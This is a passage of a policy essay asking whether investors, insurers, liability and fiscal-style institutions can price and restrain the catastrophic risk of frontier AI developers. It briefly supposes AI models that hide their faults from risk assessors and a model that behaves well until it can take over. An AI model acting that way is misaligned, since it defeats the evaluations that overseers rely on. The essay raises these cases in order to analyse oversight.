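Rules and investors could also support each other. Bayoumi and colleagues suggested that a country's yield gap could trigger closer supervision or, at a critical level, a ban on further borrowing. Closer supervision seems sensible, but the ban would be dangerous in a panic because it would force the government to cut spending when investors' fears were already damaging its economy.

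Fiscal rules might also hide useful information from lenders. *Fiscal rules and market discipline* (Ilzetzki and Thysen, 2024) models lenders who don't know how tempted a government is to overborrow. A government can show them it is reliable by limiting its borrowing. If a rule forces every government to do this, lenders may learn less about which ones would have done so anyway.

### What an equivalent for AI would need

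A bond yield changes whenever investors revise their view of a government, and the government pays more to borrow as its risk rises, even if it never defaults. An equivalent for AI would need a price that changes continuously with the risk of catastrophe. A developer that cut its monthly risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would pay less from then on, even if both figures were within its limit.

The developer would have to pay this price itself, because it would have little reason to be more careful if customers or taxpayers paid instead. It would also have to pay before any disaster, since nobody can collect payment after an unrecoverable catastrophe.

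Bondholders have a reason to watch for a growing risk of default, because they can lose money before any default happens. When the yield in the first example rose from 4 to 5 percent, everyone who held the bond lost about 8 percent of its value, although the government hadn't missed a payment. The people setting a price on AI risk would need a similar reason to get it right, which means somebody would have to lose money in a month when the danger grew but nothing went wrong.

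## Does anything play the bond market's part for AI risk?

AI developers have shareholders, lenders, insurers, customers and staff, any of whom could in principle make a dangerous developer pay more than a careful one. The common claim that AI has no counterpart to the bond market holds up well for the risk of extinction, but much less well for the risk of a billion-dollar accident.

### Why nobody can charge for extinction

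Most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on people who have no contract with the developer. Anthropic's market value was about $1.4 trillion at the end of November 2026. At $10 million a life, the deaths of everyone in the United States would count as a loss of about $3,400 trillion. If Anthropic's shares became worthless, its shareholders' loss on them would equal only about 0.04 percent of that.

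Courts couldn't shift much of the loss back to the developer, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If Anthropic caused $5 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most 28 percent, and in practice far less, because its shares would collapse. The public would bear the rest. In effect, every developer already has a free bailout for its worst accidents, which violates one of Lane's conditions for market discipline.

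A third obstacle is that money is worthless after extinction, and *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) works out how this affects prices. An asset's price depends on what it will pay in each possible future and how much people there will value the money. Nobody will value it after extinction, so those futures drop out of every asset's price in the same way. The ratio between the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date therefore doesn't depend on the probability of extinction.

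Suppose a share in a reckless developer, a share in a careful one and a government bond would each pay 100 in ten years, ignoring interest. If investors come to believe that the reckless developer has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone before then, the price of each falls from 100 to 80. The fall reflects the danger, but it penalizes the reckless developer no more than the careful one or the government.

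The gamble can even raise the reckless developer's share price. If it would double the developer's profits whenever humanity survived, the shares would be worth 0.8 × 200, or 160. Investors' fear of dying doesn't lower the price, because selling the shares wouldn't make them any safer.

Most shareholders should vote against the gamble, even though the share price would rise if it went ahead. Someone with $50,000 in the company would gain $30,000 but take on a 20 percent risk of death, which they would probably count as a loss of around $2 million.

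### Shareholders

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Outsiders can now see the company's share price every day.

Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent. The warnings took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for its rival SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

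But the disclosures concern harm to Anthropic. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company covers the harm AI could do to its shareholders and leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. He proposes that the company also file a "Public Risk Statement". That would give investors better information, but it wouldn't give them a reason to act on harms that fall on other people.

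Shareholders do have a reason to care about accidents that the company would survive, because a serious incident could bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Anthropic also warned that an incident at another developer could hurt its business by provoking a backlash against the whole industry. Its shareholders therefore have an interest in the safety of rival companies, but no way to enforce it.

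Investors also have limited power over Anthropic itself. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. The directors must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects. This arrangement may keep impatient investors from weakening safety, but it also lets management resist investors who want more caution. Investors can still sell their shares, which makes issuing new ones a more expensive way to raise money. Anthropic isn't very exposed to that at the moment because it has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

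### What happened when Anthropic announced a delay

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If investors only wanted speed, the shares should have fallen.

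Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent at the opening, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. They closed at $106.45, up almost 16 percent, which added about $190 billion to the company's value, as 정 (2026) reports in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*.

Too much else happened that day to conclude that investors rewarded Anthropic for being careful. Reuters reported that the company was about to make an announcement about the security of post-quantum encryption. In *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, Tangermann (2026) thought the encryption rumours mattered most. The shares had also dropped below the $83 offer price the week before, which attracted bargain hunters, and other AI companies' shares rose as well. Cybersecurity companies' shares gained around 10 percent, which fits the encryption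 rumours better than the delay.

The day is decent evidence that investors don't punish every delay severely, but not that they reward lower risk. Showing that they do would require many such announcements, preferably on quiet days, and evidence that shares did better after delays that really reduced danger than after ones that were only good publicity.

### Lenders

Lenders should be more cautious than shareholders because they get no share of a developer's profits if a gamble succeeds, but lose money if it bankrupts the company. Developers also need a lot of finance. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power reached $895.4 billion, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and other companies have to finance many of the data centres it will use.

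Lenders, though, mostly fear that demand will be lower than expected. If a developer fails, a lender whose loan is secured on a data centre can rent the building and its chips to another developer, so it has little reason to care which developer is safer.

Fixed payments can also make caution more expensive. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere and bring forward the repayment of debt. If Anthropic paid for its commitments evenly over ten years, they would cost about $10 billion every six weeks, and it would still owe that money if it withdrew its main models for six weeks. Heavy commitments therefore give a developer a reason to keep selling, unlike high government debt, which gives a government a reason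 to borrow less.

Lenders could still help enforce a rule that somebody else made. If a regulator could shut down a developer for exceeding its risk limit, loans to that developer would become riskier as it approached the limit, and lenders would probably charge higher interest.

### Insurers

An insurance premium is much closer to a bond yield. If a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $500 million loss, an insurer needs about $5 million a year to break even, before covering its own costs. A developer that halves the risk saves $2.5 million a year, even before any loss has occurred. Insurers can also inspect the businesses they cover. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, sold insurance against boiler explosions along with regular inspections, because preventing an explosion was cheaper than paying for it.

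In 2026 many insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI risk. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January, and W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for some of its policies. Specialists such as Munich Re, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company still sell cover, but they mostly insure businesses against errors by the AI they use or sell, with limits in the tens of millions of dollars, far below California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic incident.

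The main problem for insurers is that AI losses may all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will nearly always pay between $70 million and $130 million a year. If the companies all use the same model and would all be hit by the same flaw, the insurer has a 99 percent chance of paying nothing each year and a 1 percent chance of paying $10 billion. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has to hold far more capital.

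Anthropic expects the same difficulty on a larger scale. It told investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). When insurers exclude a loss, the developer or its customer bears it, which gives them some reason to be careful. But neither is offered a premium that falls as the risk falls.

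### Liability for small accidents and large ones

Developers will only buy insurance if they expect to pay for the harm they cause. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes using punitive damages in smaller cases to make developers pay in advance for disasters too large for anyone to pay for afterward. When an AI system causes an accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add the expected cost of the disaster that didn't happen to the damages.

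For example, suppose that releasing a model carried a 1 percent chance of a $100 million accident and a 0.01 percent chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion. No court could collect damages after the catastrophe, but if the accident happens instead, a court can award $1 billion divided by 0.01, or $100 billion. The developer then expects to pay $1 billion for the risk of catastrophe, which gives it an equally large incentive to reduce that risk before release.

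Anthropic could just about pay $100 billion. If the 0.01 percent were a chance of extinction, the same formula would give damages of $34 trillion, about 24 times what the company is worth, even counting only American lives. Anthropic could pay damages that reflected the full risk only if the chance of extinction was below roughly one in 240,000.

American courts would also have to change their practice. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, and the multiple in the example is a thousand. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of an event that never happened, using the same poor evidence that outside assessors have.

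Weil accepts that the method works only if smaller accidents have the same causes as the large one. It should suit cyberattacks and many kinds of misuse. But a model that behaved well until it could take over would cause no earlier harm for anyone to sue over.

### Catastrophe bonds and prediction markets

Catastrophe bonds look the most like government debt of all the candidates. An insurer or company sells the bond and puts the investors' money into safe assets. If a specified disaster happens before the bond matures, the seller keeps some or all of that money. Otherwise, investors get their money back with interest that includes a payment for the risk.

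Suppose investors in a developer's bond would lose everything if an AI incident caused more than $1 billion in damage within a year, and they put the chance of that at 2 percent. With safe loans paying 3 percent, they need a yield of 5.1 percent, the same as they would need from a government with a 2 percent chance of total default. If news raises their estimate to 4 percent, the bond loses about 2 percent of its value that day, and the developer has to offer a higher yield on its next bond. Because investors in either kind of bond lose money before anything has gone wrong, they have an incentive to notice rising risk early that a panel of assessors doesn't have.

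In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2025), Daniel Reti and Weil propose that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds. Insurers already use these bonds for large cyberattacks. The British insurer Beazley sold an early one for $45 million in 2023. But there doesn't yet seem to be a market in bonds tied to the conduct of a particular frontier developer, and a developer has little reason to sell one unless it would be legally liable for the damage.

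The trigger also has to be clear enough for a court and quick enough to be useful. In 2017 the World Bank sold pandemic bonds that would pay out only if deaths, spread and growth in cases met certain conditions. They paid out about $196 million for COVID-19, but only in April 2020, the month after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic. A trigger such as "a model has escaped human control" would be much harder to define than a number of deaths.

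Prediction markets can price a wider range of events, because traders only need a question that somebody can settle. But developers don't pay more when the forecast gets worse, so the forecast affects them only if a regulator or customer acts on it. A contract that pays $1 after human extinction wouldn't even provide a useful forecast, because the buyer can never collect and the price should be close to zero whatever people believe about the risk.

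One way around this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still existed at the start of 2030. If safe investments return 2 percent a year after inflation, Yudkowsky gains on average if the chance of extinction by then is above about 35 percent. The bet is in effect a loan at a high interest rate. If enough people expected the world to end, they would want to borrow like this, and interest rates would rise.

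### Interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, develop this into a way of reading the market's view of AI. People save less if they expect to be dead, because they won't be there to spend the money. They also save less if they expect to be much richer, because they will need it less. Either way, borrowers must offer more to attract savings. In a simple version of the theory, the interest rate after inflation is

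r = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly hazard of extinction and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. The coefficient γ is risk aversion, as in Growiec and Prettner's model.

If investors expected three companies each to use the full 1 percent a month in the AI Futures Project's example limit, and every catastrophe meant extinction, δ would be 0.36 and short-term interest rates would be about 36 percentage points higher. The ten-year rate on US government debt, after inflation, was 2.92 percent on 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Even if people had no impatience and expected no growth, so that the whole rate reflected extinction risk, the implied risk would be about 25 percent over ten years. With 1 percent for impatience, growth of 1.75 percent and γ equal to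 1, the implied risk is less than 2 percent over ten years.

Some data support the theory. Using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term interest rates. When they first made the argument, 30- to 50-year rates were low. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explained in a less technical version that this meant either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong.

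Rates have since risen. In August 2026, inflation-adjusted borrowing costs in major economies were at their highest in more than a decade, as Robertson (2026) reports in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*. But AI companies and governments were both selling more bonds, which would raise rates even without any concern about extinction. The American rate rose by 0.29 percentage points in ten days in November. If extinction risk alone explained that rise, the implied chance of extinction over a decade would have increased by almost 3 percentage points. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) instead attributes yields that week to investors expecting the central bank to raise rates against inflation.

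Andrews and Farboodi tried to isolate AI's effect using 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. If the simple theory is right, the average release either lowered expected growth or reduced the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd for faster AI progress to convince investors that extinction was less likely, so yields probably fell for some other reason.

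One possibility, from Caleb Maresca, is that the gains from AI go mostly to people who own risky assets, so the people who set the price of safe bonds don't expect to be richer. In his model, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi also mention Björkegren's finding that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases with published weights. This is what we would expect if investors feared irreversible releases, but it has many other possible explanations.

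A trader who recognises the danger of extinction early can profit by betting against long-term bonds, because the bet gains value if interest rates rise as others come to agree. The trader benefits only if this happens while there is still time to spend the money.

Even if interest rates perfectly reflected the risk of extinction from AI, they would give AI developers little reason to reduce it. A higher risk would raise borrowing costs for home buyers and governments as well as for the developers who created it, and a developer that halved its own risk would receive only a tiny share of the resulting savings.

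### Employees and customers

Employees have better information than investors and can act before a disaster. In July 2026, many employees of the frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement about the pressure on each company not to slow down alone. A developer that lost many of its best researchers would fall behind, which would hurt it far more than most fines.

Signing the statement is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, though, and it describes a problem that staff at one company can't solve by themselves. Some staff have gone further. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, and that a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day of the listing. But when the most worried people leave, the company loses the staff most likely to object from inside. Those who stay often own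 shares, so their savings depend on the company's commercial success.

Customers care if a model deletes their files or leaks their data, and they can leave quickly, so developers have a good commercial reason to make models reliable. That reason doesn't extend to preventing extinction, because buying from a careful company makes a customer no safer while others buy from a reckless one.

Some customers want fewer restrictions, and the US government, a large customer, has punished a developer for keeping a safeguard. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

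The table sets the candidates against Lane's conditions, which are an open market, good information, no expected bailout and a borrower who responds.

| Candidate | Harm it can price | Who pays | Acts before the event? | Condition it mainly fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Accidents that hurt profits | Shareholders | Yes | Response, since founders keep control |
| Lenders | Default, mostly from weak demand | Developer | Yes | Information about safety |
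| Insurers | Insurable accidents | Developer or its customers | Yes | Open market, since cover is scarce |
| Liability | Harm up to the developer's assets | Developer | Only through fear of being sued | No bailout |
| Catastrophe bonds | Clearly defined disasters | Developer, if it sponsors them | Yes | Open market, which barely exists |
| Prediction markets | Events that traders live to settle | Traders | Yes | Response |
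| Interest rates | Extinction, mixed with growth and much else | All borrowers | Yes, if investors notice | Response |
| Employees | Whatever they object to | Developer, in lost staff | Yes | Response, since others can replace them |
| Customers | Poor reliability and security | Developer, in lost sales | Sometimes | Information about catastrophic risk |

### Making developers pay by law

A government could create some of the missing pressure by making insurance compulsory. American law requires nuclear operators to buy about $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to worry about the others' safety, and the industry set up its own inspectors after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. *When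 Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours a similar scheme for AI, in which developers must insure against catastrophic accidents with a specialised insurer, perhaps one they own together.

Compulsory cover should work well up to its limit. The developer and insurer lose nothing more from damage above the limit, so neither has a financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster rather than a $16 billion one. The insurer also has to estimate the risk, and because it has few past losses to learn from, it will rely on the same tests and experts as a regulator. Its advantage over a regulator is that it loses money if its estimate is too low, at least when an accident leaves survivors who can make claims.

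A charge on assessed risk could in theory cover extinction too, because the developer would pay each month in advance. But with American lives alone valued at $3,400 trillion, a 1 percent monthly risk would cost $34 trillion a month. Anthropic's entire revenue in the third quarter of 2026, $17 billion, would cover a monthly risk of only about one in 600,000 throughout the quarter. A charge that reflected the full harm would therefore amount to a ban at anything close to the risk levels people now discuss, and no government could collect it.

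A government might set a lower charge, such as $100 million a month for each tenth of a percentage point of risk. A developer at 1 percent would pay $1 billion a month, and halving its risk would save it half of that. Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that a charge works better than a cap when each extra unit of pollution does about the same damage and nobody knows what it costs to reduce. Extinction risk is like that, since the second percentage point is about as bad as the first. But an AI regulator can't measure the risk or set the charge equal to the damage, as Weitzman's regulator can with pollution.

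Measurement is the bigger problem. Suppose developer A has a true monthly risk of 0.5 percent, which assessors estimate correctly. Developer B has a true risk of 1.5 percent, but assessors estimate it at 0.3 percent because its model hides its faults. A pays $500 million and B pays $300 million. If assessors underestimated everyone's risk by the same factor, the government could correct for it by raising the rate. When the errors differ, the charge favors developers whose risk is hardest to detect, and companies can save money by lowering the estimate without lowering the risk.

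### How much restraint markets already provide

Amodei makes the best case that competition can make developers safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in that practice. He reports a similar effect among customers. This pressure doesn't require anyone to put a number on the risk of extinction, and it works before a disaster happens.

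Commercial pressure may also reduce catastrophic risks. A company that doesn't want its model to break into a customer's network has to learn to monitor and control it, and the same methods may help against a more dangerous model. Anthropic has over a trillion dollars of market value to lose from a serious incident, far more than California's fine of up to $1 million for violating a safety framework. According to Nolan, the company has also been moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security. The day after the announcement, an analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) rated the shares a buy.

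But much of this depends on Anthropic's managers wanting to be careful. The share structure lets them delay a model even if investors object, but it would also let them refuse a delay that investors wanted. Mowshowitz read the October filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI so as not to lose to rivals, and concluded that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own. The November delay shows that he was at least partly too pessimistic. Still, Amodei proposed that the law should make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, while Anthropic committed to a trial of only 14 days. The difference is a rough measure of how much a company will do voluntarily while its competitors keep going.

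Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that voluntary monitoring can work. Amodei compares the evaluators now working inside Anthropic to the supervisors who sit in banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf expects evaluators without legal backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop fraud at Enron, which paid it well. His comparison may be unfair to the evaluators, since METR has published criticism of Anthropic. But Anthropic chose what METR could see and redacted much of what METR found, which a bank can't do to its regulator.

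Markets therefore do restrain developers, especially over accidents that customers would notice and courts could assess damages for. Governments could strengthen this restraint with stricter liability and compulsory insurance, and catastrophe bonds might then give early warning that a developer was becoming more dangerous. None of this restrains developers from risking extinction, because the only price that responds to that risk is an interest rate that everyone pays. A government that wants to limit the risk of extinction has to set and enforce the limit itself, and investors won't charge it more to borrow if it sets the limit too high.

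## Which fiscal lessons still apply?

Without pressure from investors, discipline has to come from the design of the limit and from the people who run it. Finance ministries have decades of experience with both. Some of their lessons apply to AI almost unchanged, but others would be dangerous to follow.

### Staying well below the limit

If a government targets the highest debt it can bear, one bad year would push it past that maximum. The IMF's guide *How to Calibrate Fiscal Rules* (2018) therefore sets the debt ceiling below it. Economists simulate many possible futures in which growth, interest rates and exchange rates vary about as much as they have in the country's past. They then look for a starting debt level that would keep the government under the maximum in, say, 95 percent of those futures. That level becomes the ceiling, and the gap between it and the maximum is the buffer.

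Suppose the maximum is 90 percent of GDP and unexpected events typically move the debt ratio up or down by 4 points a year. If these movements are independent from year to year, the typical movement over six years is 4 × √6, or about 10 points. To be 95 percent sure of ending below the maximum, the government needs a margin of 1.645 times that, or about 16 points, so it should set its ceiling at 74 percent.

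A 16-point buffer still fails in a bad decade. Minarik reports that the combined debt ratio of OECD countries rose from 71.9 percent in 2007 to 104.4 percent in 2012, an increase of just over twice the buffer. The last asset bubble of similar size had been almost eighty years earlier, so a ministry that looked only at recent decades would have expected much smaller shocks.

An AI developer needs a buffer mainly because nobody knows its risk exactly. Suppose assessors typically err by a factor of three in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). For the developer to be 95 percent sure that the true risk is under 1 percent a month, the estimate has to be below 1 percent divided by 3^1.645, or about 0.16 percent.

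| Typical error in the estimate | Highest estimate allowed, to be 95% sure | To be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.32% | 0.20% |
| Factor of 3 | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Factor of 5 | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| Factor of 10 | 0.02% | 0.005% |

Leaving out the buffer matters because errors in the risk estimates don't cancel. Suppose assessors rate two developers at 1 percent, but one estimate is a third of the true risk and the other is three times the true risk. The true risks are then 3 percent and 0.33 percent, which average 1.67 percent rather than 1 percent.

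The fiscal method depends on a record of past shocks, which AI lacks. Nobody has compared estimates of catastrophic risk with the true figures, so the factor of three is a judgement. A developer could also argue that its assessors are unusually accurate, because an error factor of two instead of three would double its allowance. This incentive is useful if the developer responds by giving assessors better access, but harmful if it looks for assessors who sound more certain.

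Minarik says finance ministries should put known pressures, such as an ageing population, into the forecast and keep the buffer for surprises. This distinction matters even more for AI, where rising capability is a known pressure. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the hazard rises more than sixfold between months 16 and 18, from 0.18 to 1.20 a month. A developer whose buffer covered only estimation error would use all of it in those two months, even if nobody made a mistake. If the hazard could double before the next assessment, the highest safe estimate falls from 0.16 to 0.08 percent.

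A government can also rebuild its buffer after a crisis, whereas a developer can't recover any part of a cumulative risk budget that it has used. The developer therefore needs its whole buffer before the dangerous models arrive.

### What fiscal councils achieve

A government that makes its own forecasts can comply with a deficit limit on paper by making them too optimistic. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone*, found that euro-area governments were especially prone to this when their deficits were already above the 3 percent limit. They kept predicting that the deficit would soon fall back below it. Fiscal rules alone didn't eliminate the bias, but it was smaller in countries where an independent institution made the forecasts.

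Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019) reached a similar result with IMF data in *Independent Fiscal Councils*. Countries with councils had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and complied with their fiscal rules more often. Part of this may be selection, because governments that want to be careful are more likely to set up councils. Earlier work by Debrun and Kinda suggests that the better results are associated with legal independence, a role in monitoring the rules and a strong media presence, rather than with simply having a council.

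Councils are also easy to disable. Hungary set one up in 2009. After the council criticised the plans of the government elected the following year, that government withdrew most of the council's money and disbanded its staff.

AI companies have a motive to underestimate their risks, just as a finance ministry with a deficit of 3.2 percent has a motive to report one below a 3 percent limit. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society about limits on AI. The experts generally agreed that companies may underestimate their risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. An independent assessor should reduce this bias for the same reason that a fiscal council does.

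A fiscal council builds its reputation by publishing deficit forecasts, because a year or two later everyone can see whether the council or the finance ministry was closer. AI assessors can't build a reputation this way, since a month without a catastrophe provides no comparable test of their estimates. Independence can therefore make risk estimates more honest, but it won't do much to correct errors that everyone in the field shares.

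### Who chooses, pays and silences the AI auditors

AI companies are starting to get outside watchdogs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", and named METR as an example. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models.

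The other kind comes from the White House accord that six companies signed in September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies have until January 31 to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor could start work a month before there are standards to audit against. The administration announced no means of enforcement, and President Trump described the accord as "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

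The embedded evaluators clearly seem to have better access than auditors. They can follow a training run as it happens and ask staff about it, while an auditor sees only what the contract covers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm could agree to a narrow scope, find nothing wrong within it and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a general endorsement. She writes that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits. The gap she describes is real, although she runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter requirements.

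Appointment is a weakness of both arrangements, because the company picks its own examiner. The pool of qualified people is also small. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of a serious incident at OpenAI is married to someone who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says the appointment came after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. Researchers reply, correctly, that people from frontier companies are well suited to judging what models can do. Fiscal councils hire former finance ministry officials for the same reason.

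METR does better on funding. Curi reports that METR says it takes no money from frontier developers. METR discloses on its website, however, that several of them give it free access and computing credits, which it uses for research and evaluations. A company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw this support, but it would have to do so publicly. A company that hires an auditor under the accord will presumably pay the auditor itself.

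AI evaluators fall furthest short of a fiscal council in their power to publish. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR published, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary. Some of this evidence should stay secret, but the company under examination shouldn't decide which. A government office that had read the full report could rule on disputed redactions, or at least state publicly whether the missing parts would change a reader's conclusions.

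An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who chooses and pays auditors. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7 percent of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, when the true share was 59 percent. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants polluted less.

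An AI regulator could immediately copy Gujarat's random assignment of auditors and the common fund that paid them. Repeat measurements would be harder to copy, because a second team can rerun a test of hacking skill but nobody can remeasure the probability of catastrophe. The regulator would therefore lack part of what kept the auditors in Gujarat honest.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), moves in this direction. Government examiners do all the work at first, because no healthy market in private examiners exists yet. In the second phase, each developer also picks an accredited private examiner for each type of risk. In the third, the developer picks one and the government assigns another. The government still carries out a share of the examinations in every phase, partly to check the private ones, and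 it alone decides whether a developer's safety framework is good enough.

Public examiners need protection too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the US government's centre for AI standards, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wants its country's developers to stay ahead has reason to prefer low estimates of risk, much as the Hungarian government had reason to prefer optimistic forecasts. Fixed terms and multi-year budgets would help in both cases.

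### A crude limit or an accurate one

The 3 percent limit on deficits is crude because it allows too much borrowing in a boom and too little in a slump. The EU tried to fix this by adding rules that adjust for the state of the economy, along with allowances for reforms and investment, until the official guide to the rules ran to well over a hundred pages. The adjusted rules were less accurate than they seemed, because they relied on estimates that economists later revised. The complexity also caused political problems. Minarik thinks the public doesn't understand complex budget rules and has grown cynical as politicians ignore them. Politicians then hesitate to ask voters to make sacrifices for a system they don't trust.

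One problem with simple limits is that governments learn to get around them. Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What Do Deficits Tell Us about Debt?*, found that EU governments used accounting adjustments to report smaller deficits once the limits were in force. The borrowing still showed up in their debt, which rose by more than the reported deficits could explain. Comparing two measures that should agree is a good way to catch such adjustments.

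A limit can also turn into a target. *Bunching at 3 Percent* (Caselli and Wingender 2018) found that the 3 percent deficit limit made both large deficits and large surpluses rarer, as governments moved toward the limit from both sides. A developer that could easily keep its risk to 0.2 percent a month might likewise relax if the law allowed 1 percent. Radiation regulators address this problem by requiring employers to keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable, even for workers far below the limit. A limit on AI risk should come with the same duty.

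For AI, the choice is between something inspectors can count, such as the share of computing power that goes to safety research, and the assessed risk itself. Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts about a related measure, the total computing power used to train a model. Some experts liked it because outsiders can measure and verify it. Others thought companies could game it and that it would soon stop working. They widely agreed that it shouldn't be the only test of whether a model is too dangerous, but they also agreed that there were no reliable methods for estimating risk. The survey dates from late 2024, and such methods still don't exist.

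Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much gaming would weaken a rule. With the model's strongly diminishing returns, raising safety research's share of computing power from 5 to 25 percent would speed up learning by a factor of about 1.7. If the developer relabeled other work as safety research, so that half of the increase was fake and the true share was 15 percent, learning would still speed up by a factor of about 1.45. The rule would keep roughly 60 percent of its benefit because the first additions of computing power help most.

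Gaming a limit that relies on assessors' estimates can do more damage. A developer that persuades its assessors to report a third of the true risk can run three times the permitted risk, and nobody may ever find out.

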